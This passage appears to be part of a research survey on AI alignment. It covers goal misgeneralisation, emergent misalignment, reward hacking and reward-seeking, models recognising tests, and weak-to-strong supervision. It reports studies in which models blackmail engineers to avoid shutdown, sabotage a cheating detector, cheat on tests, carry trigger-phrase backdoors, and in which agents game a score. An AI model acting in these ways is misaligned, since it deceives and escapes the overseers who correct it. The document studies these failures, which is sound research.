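Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced the best-known example in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it tended to ignore the coin and run to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, much as the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers about simple scenes.

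Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. But this fix depended on someone noticing that the coin had always been in the same place, and a language model's training data contain far more coincidences than anyone could list.

Attempts to fix such weaknesses have been less successful in the board game Go. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could beat their program. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond until it was too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

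KataGo was still playing to win, so this was a failure of ability. It had learned by playing against itself, and such positions rarely came up in those games. Its developers later added some of them to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. These changes blocked some known attacks, but newly trained attackers won most of their games against all three versions, largely with variations on the same ring.

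Part of the difference is that the attackers in Go kept looking for the remaining gaps, while nobody was searching for new places to put the coin. Most people who use a language model aren't looking for its weaknesses, so the Go result probably overstates how often trained behaviour fails in ordinary use. It is a better guide to what happens when a person or another AI model is trying to make it fail.

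### How a narrow lesson spreads

Training can also change behaviour in situations that seem unrelated to it. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model about other topics, such as what it thought of humans. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were clearly hostile or harmful. Some favoured AI enslaving people, which the training data had never mentioned. The original model gave no hostile or harmful answers to these questions. The fine-tuned model gave them much less often on a broader set of questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

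In a later version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers contained the same flawed code, but the model no longer gave hostile answers to other questions. So the flaws alone can't have caused the effect, which seems to depend on what the code implies about its writer's character, since a teacher and a saboteur might write identical programs.

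In another version, the model was trained to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. After training, it gave hostile answers only when that phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

Betley and colleagues had written the bad behaviour into the training data. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in November 2025 that something similar could follow from cheating that a model picks up by itself. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early with a signal that every test had passed. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed such cheating.

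"Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" describes a model that learned to cheat in training and, at about the same time, became worse on every measure of misbehaviour in the study. When asked to help write a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, the model tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary RLHF on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

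Adding one line to the training instructions that permitted cheating reduced the other misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts. The model earned the same rewards for the same acts, so what it learned must have depended on whether those acts broke a rule.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that removing bad examples from the training data often works surprisingly poorly as a way to avoid these problems. They and their colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a version of Gemini that had learned by imitating another model's answers. It was sometimes confused about the date and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but dropping those prompts altogether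 didn't. The model was evidently also picking up the traits from examples that looked harmless, and the researchers still don't know which ones or how.

### Supervisors outside their own subject

Burns and colleagues found that strong students outperformed their weak supervisors, but they tested the students on the same kinds of question used in training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, found that the ordinary method fails when the kind of data changes, and often leaves the student worse than its supervisors, which makes the performance gap recovered negative.

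The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each of them while it trains the student. Suppose three supervisors put the probability of "yes" at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. A plain average is 0.4, which would push the student towards "no". With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the target becomes

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.61,$$

which pushes it towards "yes". In tests on images, text and human preferences, RAVEN did more than 30 per cent better than the alternatives on unfamiliar data and at least as well on familiar data. It also tended to give more weight to the more accurate supervisors.

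Weighting the supervisors' labels should help when some supervisors handle the new situation better than others. If every reviewer approves unsafe code that has tidy comments, no set of weights will produce the right label.

### Learning what the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests, assigns the reward. Every training task has one, so a model might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-meaning one as long as the grader rewards the right things.

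Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They didn't put the new belief in the prompt, because a capable model might not accept it, or might recognise a test. Instead they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that treated the belief as fact. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred feature *f* and that users preferred the opposite, ¬*f*. Another copy learned the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy's code has feature *f*, the measure of reward-seeking is

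$$R(\text{grader } f,\ \text{users } \neg f) - R(\text{grader } \neg f,\ \text{users } f).$$

The features were matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. If 70 per cent of the first copy's programs have the feature and 30 per cent of the second's, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. (For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, so that features which were already very common or very rare would count fairly.)

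The documents have to state both preferences because models tend to assume that everyone wants the same thing. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

The researchers first checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

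Another test replaced style with honesty. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Copy of o3 | After learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | After learning that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

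The later copy broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after reading the ones about finishing tasks, so those documents didn't make it dishonest. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it almost never broke its promise. This is reassuring only while the model expects a grader to check its honesty.

Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also made it more of a reward-seeker. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points. Anthropic's technique of telling the model that cheating is acceptable reduces such side effects, but Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that some can remain.

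The trend in o3 was stronger in some tasks than in others, and it may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning won't always produce reward-seekers, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

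### Why some traits spread

A trait can become more common in training even if the grader never rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a rule from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to predict when this will happen. In the simplest case, where each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward, the rule is

$$\Delta T = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar r}$$

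Here *T* is the share of answers with the trait, *r* is an answer's reward, *r̄* is the average reward, and *z* is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait get higher rewards on average than answers without it.

Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4, because the model happens to flatter most when it also has a good answer. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives an increase of 0.1, so flattery rises from 50 to 60 per cent of answers, even if the grader gives no credit for flattery itself.

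Real training doesn't update answers in quite this way, but in simulations of a common training method, the Price equation matched the rise and fall of traits very closely. A trait that none of the answers showed couldn't spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) sets out a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

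To see why, suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training, all on one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task can succeed in all 1,000 rounds, and so can the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward. If the same rounds are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each task-specific trick can succeed in only about ten rounds, while the general strategy can still succeed in all 1,000.

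More varied training is the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Moving the coin around during training stops an agent from learning to go right, but it doesn't stop a model from learning to do whatever scores well, since that works wherever the coin is. Doing what users want is also a general strategy, and it would score just as well if the graders were accurate. More varied training favours both strategies over tricks that work only in some situations, but it can't by itself determine which of the two a model will learn.

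### Teaching the reasons for rules

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow lesson, perhaps good behaviour can too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models, which would sometimes blackmail an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. The researchers decided that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while in the scenarios the model had tools and acted on its own.

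They tried several sets of extra training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
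| A larger set of those explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples of good behaviour closely resembled the test, but they hardly helped until the AI in them also gave its reasons. The advice worked as well as the largest set while using about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the user had the dilemma in those conversations and the AI only had to discuss it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written statement of values.

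Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues therefore think training on the test is risky, because it hides the problem without doing much to fix it.

Training that looked nothing like the test had some success. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's statement of values and stories about AIs that behave admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

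OpenAI has found something similar. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on three.

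In a stricter version, all the special conversations were about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent. This is a striking gain from training on health conversations, though the score is still poor.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an outside replication, reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their synthetic data weren't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

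### Rules without examples

Anthropic has proposed adding a training stage before fine-tuning, called *model spec midtraining*, to teach a model what its rules are and why they exist. The model is trained on many invented documents about the rules, then fine-tuned on examples of following them. Anthropic hopes the model will then follow the rules for the intended reasons, and so also in cases the examples don't cover.

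In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training with a game in which the model decides which ship to send on a trading run. One group of models was first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both groups were then trained on examples in which the charter and profit pointed to the same ship. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time. As in CoinRun, the training examples fitted two goals, and here the documents determined which one the model learned.

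But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the first group's rate of following the charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. In conversation, the models still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as readily as before, so a tester who only talked to them would have missed the change.

Another experiment tested whether models followed rules they had read about but never practised. The charter had seven rules, and fine-tuning gave examples of only five. The largest model learned those five perfectly, but it followed the other two only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that hadn't read the documents. Reading the documents raised a second model's rate only from 26 to 37 per cent. Both models gained less when the documents described the other two rules without any examples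 of an AI following them.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. One model reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose profit anyway.

These results contradict Anthropic's less directly than they appear to. The charter was fictional, whereas ideas about honesty and harm appear throughout pretraining data, so later training may only need to reinforce them. Baines and colleagues also say that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies. But real training data surely contain some examples that reward the wrong thing, and if 2 per cent can outweigh a large collection of documents about values, developers can't rely on the documents to make up for flawed judgements later. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer leading models that still sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting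 as agents in test scenarios.

### Models that recognise tests

Almost all the evidence that good behaviour carries over comes from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is one. In September 2026, a researcher at OpenAI made this objection in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, names the author as Dan Selsam. (Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project.)

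Selsam argues that models increasingly understand their circumstances. They will read the safety procedures and the code they run in, and they will recognise when researchers stage an opportunity to misbehave. Meanwhile, developers will keep training them to score well on measures of good behaviour. "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not," he writes. He thinks AI may already have reached the highest level of ability at which anyone can trust reassuring results.

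A small calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Start with even odds that a model is badly motivated. Suppose that a well-motivated model always passes a test, and that a badly motivated one passes half the time if it doesn't recognise the test and always if it does. If it never recognises tests, ten passes in a row bring the probability of bad motives down to about 0.1 per cent. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it passes each one with a probability of 0.95, and after ten passes the probability of bad motives is still

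$$\frac{0.95^{10}}{1 + 0.95^{10}} \approx 0.37.$$

If the model recognises every test, its passes give no evidence about its motives. A failure is evidence of bad motives in all three cases, because only a badly motivated model ever fails in this example. Selsam therefore treats bad results as strong evidence. He points to the swarm of about a thousand AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Some of the agents sacrificed themselves for the group. He thinks nobody would have predicted this from the rewards they were trained on.

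Højmark and colleagues had already seen models do what Selsam describes. When they put the grader's preference in the prompt, one model sided with users because it predicted that graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the behaviour, so we can't tell from them how common it is.

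But the same work partly counters Selsam's claim that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new. Højmark and colleagues used training to change the beliefs of a late copy of o3, and found that its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. They searched its answers, and those of the other models in the study, for signs of doubt about the invented documents and found no clear cases.

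Developers can also look inside a model for signs that it is aware of a grader. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic that found such signs in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The same approach might show how a model acts when it doesn't think anyone is scoring it.

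Neither method fully resolves the objection. A more capable model might realise that someone had planted its beliefs, and researchers can suppress only the signs of recognition they know how to find. The objection also explains some good results less well than others. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 19 per cent of Anthropic's scenarios after training on the first drafts of the advice and about 1 per cent after training on the rewritten version. Recognition could explain that difference only if the rewriting had made Claude much better at spotting tests, and the rewriting was about ethics.

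## What experiments on existing models can show

Even if a model doesn't recognise a test, somebody needs to know the right answers to score it. This makes it hard to study the supervision of broadly superhuman models before they exist, because the cases that cause concern are those where people don't know the right answers, and without them nobody can tell whether a method worked. In the code review example, someone would need a better way to judge long programs to find out that reviewers judge only 60 per cent of them correctly.

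Bowkis and colleagues think that AI safety researchers can now reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people, because those are the only models on which they can tell whether a method has worked. The same methods may fail on stronger models.

Researchers usually get around the dilemma by giving the supervisor less information than the person scoring the experiment. They choose a task with known answers, hide the answers from the supervisor, and use them only to measure the result.

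### Substitutes for a superhuman model

Researchers have used or proposed four main substitutes for people supervising a superhuman model:

| Substitute | Who stands in for the human | Where the truth comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model supervises a large one | The small model | Existing datasets with known answers | Human kinds of mistake, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
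| Non-experts judge a model's work | The non-experts | Experts | Work that the experts would misjudge too |
| A model works on research finished after its training ended | Reviewers who don't know how the research turned out | The finished research | Questions that nobody has managed to answer |
| People judge or learn from a narrowly superhuman system | The best human experts | The rules of a game, a proof checker or the system itself | Open-ended work with no such test |

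Small models are the most convenient, because researchers can try any pair of models on any task without recruiting anyone. Using non-experts, as in sandwiching, brings in real human mistakes and also works for fuzzy tasks that experts can judge. Bowkis and colleagues want more experiments of this kind, especially on tasks where pieces of evidence are connected in complicated ways.

They also propose using finished research. An agent could receive the notes, meeting records and code from partway through a project, and researchers could compare how it continues with what the original team did. Older models could be tested on more projects, because more research has come out since their training ended, but they are also weaker. Kirgis and colleagues used two recent papers in a similar way.

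Bowkis and colleagues also suggest asking agents to predict sets of related events. Nobody knows the answers when the agent makes its predictions, but the predictions can later be checked against what happened. This is closer than most tests to the situation that causes concern, though it works only for questions whose answers will become known.

### Why small-model results may look too good

Burns and colleagues concede two differences between their experiments and the real problem. Both probably make their results look better than they should.

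People may be easier to imitate than the small models that acted as supervisors in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization". The large models trained in those experiments had never practised predicting a small model's mistakes, whereas a superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think. It could therefore more easily learn to give the answer its supervisor would give, instead of the answer it knows to be right. When the experimenters included the supervisor's opinion in the question, so that the large models could copy it, PGR (the share of the performance gap recovered) fell almost to zero, though predicting a person's opinion is harder than copying one.

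The other is leakage from pretraining, since the large models' pretraining data probably included human answers to similar questions. Nobody has written superhuman answers to include in such data, and knowledge that a model develops on its own, for instance through reinforcement learning, may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues expect leakage to help prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompts may work especially well on tasks similar to those in the pretraining data.

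Their image experiment, with AlexNet as the supervisor, avoided this leakage. The students were two versions of DINO, a system that learns from unlabelled pictures. The team left DINO itself unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using the labels that AlexNet gave to 40,000 pictures. They then tested it on 10,000 others:

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
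|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Stronger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The stronger student was more accurate, but it recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy it could have reached with correct labels, and that gap was wider. Leakage can't explain either result. However, people can name what is in a picture, and the categories mostly correspond to visible differences that DINO could learn from pictures alone. A concept such as honesty may not be as easy to distinguish. A simple classifier on top of a fixed model also has little capacity to learn AlexNet's particular mistakes, so the experiment reveals little about the danger that a student will imitate its supervisor's errors.

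Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise the strongest available models, to see whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors. This would replace a small model's mistakes with human ones. The leakage would remain, because the strong models are trained on internet text, which includes many answers written by adults.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

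Narrowly superhuman systems can avoid the leakage problem, since some of what they have learned has never appeared in human writing. Such systems already exist because AI abilities are uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these abilities "jagged", since leading systems match experts on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

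They started from the lines of play that AlphaZero considers before each move. For a given position, they compared the line it chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a set of weights *v* that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup>* is AlphaZero's internal activity at step *t* of the chosen line, and *z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>* is its activity at the same step of a rejected line. The weights therefore identify something more present in the chosen line than in the rejected one. The researchers kept as many weights as possible at zero so that each set would represent a single idea. The method needs no human labels. An AI safety post, *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, connects it with the search for ways to extract knowledge from superhuman systems.

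Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate idea could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that seldom picked the same moves as the final one in positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only the ideas that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

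Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of these ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

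In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into a pawn move that weakened the protection around Black's king, and then brought the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. White is better after the trade only because of the weakness around Black's king, and would otherwise be losing. The grandmaster who studied this idea went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

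This gives some reason to hope that people can learn from systems more capable than themselves, but the study had only four players and no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves anyway. Even after the lesson, these players missed more than half of the solutions.

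Other work on chess suggests that a model's knowledge gets harder to translate into human terms as the model nears its final decision. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early stages of its processing, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the later ones. The later stages might still contain those ideas in a form the researchers' method couldn't read.

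### What a proof checker adds

Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's results show how good its judgement is. But developers can't use a model's own opinion to tell whether it is honest. They need an independent source of truth. In mathematics, a proof checker provides one even for work that people can't judge.

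Proof checkers make it possible to test leading experts on work too hard for any of them to do themselves, which studies of human reviewers haven't done. Researchers could now give leading mathematicians AI proofs of results as difficult as the Riemann hypothesis, written in ordinary mathematical language, and ask them to judge the proofs with and without AI help. Comparing their judgments with a proof checker's results on formal versions would show how often the mathematicians were right.

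First Proof, a project that tests AI on hard mathematical problems, shows how much work human monitoring would take. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, its organisers paid experts to spend two days at Harvard grading AI answers. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The graders accepted proofs with minor flaws that looked easy to repair, and some answers were borderline.

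The same approach could test for a human simulator. Developers could train a model on mathematicians' verdicts about proofs they can judge, then ask it about proofs the mathematicians misjudge. If the model repeated the mathematicians' mistakes instead of agreeing with the proof checker, it would have learned to predict mathematicians rather than to judge proofs.

Someone who turns an ordinary proof into Lean may repair gaps along the way, so a formal version that Lean accepts doesn't prove that the original was sound. A fair test also needs proofs known to be wrong, and failing to formalise a proof doesn't show that it is wrong. Researchers could plant errors, or use arguments for statements that have been formally disproved. But planted errors might be easier to find than the ones a model makes by itself.

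A larger limitation is that a model might learn to judge proofs correctly and still imitate people on questions about safety. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of ways to train models with less human judgement, argues that such methods depend on how independent and valid their evidence is. Proof checkers provide independent, valid evidence in mathematics, but no comparable source exists for honesty.

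### Nine agents and a score

Experiments with small supervisors are easy to score automatically, so AI agents can run them too. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a trial of this at Anthropic. A weak model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a student with 4 billion, which had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. This task was much like the reward modelling task on which students did worst in 2023. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

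They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could read each other's findings, share code, train models and send predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The correct labels stayed on the server. In five days, with a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 at a total cost of about $18,000.

The researchers had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. In a second run without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the agents still reached almost three times the human score.

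One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels by using the strong model's own opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor prefers answer A and is right 60 per cent of the time on questions like this one. Before any training, the strong model gives A only a 20 per cent chance of being the better answer. Bayes' rule combines the two opinions:

$$P(A \text{ is better}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.27$$

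The strong model therefore trains on a label that favours B. The method then repeats the process, using the trained model's predictions to better estimate when the supervisor is reliable.

Another method, which scored 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit which examples the strong model treats as similar. The researchers describe it as "alien", although it resembles the mechanism Lang and colleagues describe, in which correctly labelled neighbours can outweigh a wrong label. The researchers could understand all the agents' methods, and spent far less time checking them than they would have needed to invent them. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results.

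The researchers tested two of the methods on new datasets, in which the student judged answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code. The best method transferred to both, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate on code.

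The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which answers people found helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, a strong model that gave A a 50 per cent chance would leave the combined probability at 60 per cent, the same as the supervisor's estimate. The researchers suspect that a better way of measuring the model's preferences would help, since they had tried only a forced choice between A and B.

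The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For instance, they changed one answer at a time to see which label raised the PGR.

The researchers therefore recommend testing such methods on datasets that the agents have never worked with. This matters even when agents follow the rules, because they can learn a little about the correct answers from every score. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from choosing methods that happened to suit those test questions. If the student were superhuman, nobody would have the correct labels needed for scoring. The result is good evidence that agents can greatly improve on existing methods when their attempts can be scored. The transfer tests, which had mixed results, are more relevant to situations where scoring is impossible.

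### Fixes for ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) gave agents a broader task. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior in models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to reduce it by retraining a small model. Each method got about half an hour of training, and the agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

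Three to five public tests measured each failure. The score was the geometric mean of how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covered on each test. A method that covered 90 per cent on two tests and 10 per cent on a third would score

$$(0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1)^{1/3} \approx 0.43,$$

compared with an ordinary average of 0.63. If it left any test unimproved, it would score zero. This makes it harder to do well by exploiting a weakness in one test. The best methods scored between 26 per cent, for sycophancy, and 96 per cent, for reward hacking.

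Chen and colleagues withheld a further test for each failure. On these tests, models trained with the agents' top-scoring method did better than the untrained model in all ten cases. The fixes also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. They usually reduced the bad behaviour in conversations with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents new situations to provoke it. When the agents had optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over.

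The best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents typically tried about 150 methods for each failure.

The fixes may have made the models less capable. A method failed the check for lost ability only if the loss was statistically significant, so a method could pass despite a drop of about ten points. Chen and colleagues report that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

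In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the early version's score on the ten failures to 65 per cent. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The weaker model successfully trained the stronger one under fairly realistic conditions, but the gap in ability was small, with the two models scoring 156 and 158 on one index of general ability.

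The withheld tests and larger models make these results more convincing than a high score on the original tests would be. But people already knew how to recognise all ten failures, and every test depended on that knowledge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents would have nothing to work towards if a failure were too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. They also didn't check whether the fixes would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

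### What a convincing experiment would need

A better experiment could combine several of the substitutes. Non-experts, with optional AI help, might judge a model's work on research that finished after the model's pretraining ended. Developers would train the model on those judgements. Experts who know how the research turned out would then score the model on the parts that the non-experts were likely to misjudge. The non-experts would make human mistakes, the task would be fuzzy, and the model couldn't have read the results in pretraining.

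The researchers would have to keep the experts' scores hidden until they had chosen a method. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, though they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. The researchers should also compare the result with accepting everything the model produces, as Recchia and colleagues did.

A further test would be to use the trained model as a reward model for training another. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models predicted preferences, but didn't train other models against them. Reinforcement learning might expose mistakes that rarely appear in an ordinary set of test questions.

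The experiment would also have to be large. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of serious failure on each independent case, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. To bring that below 5 per cent takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298,$$

or about 300 cases. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000. An agent can spend days on a single research project, so researchers may be able to rule out common failures on fuzzy tasks long before they can rule out rare ones.

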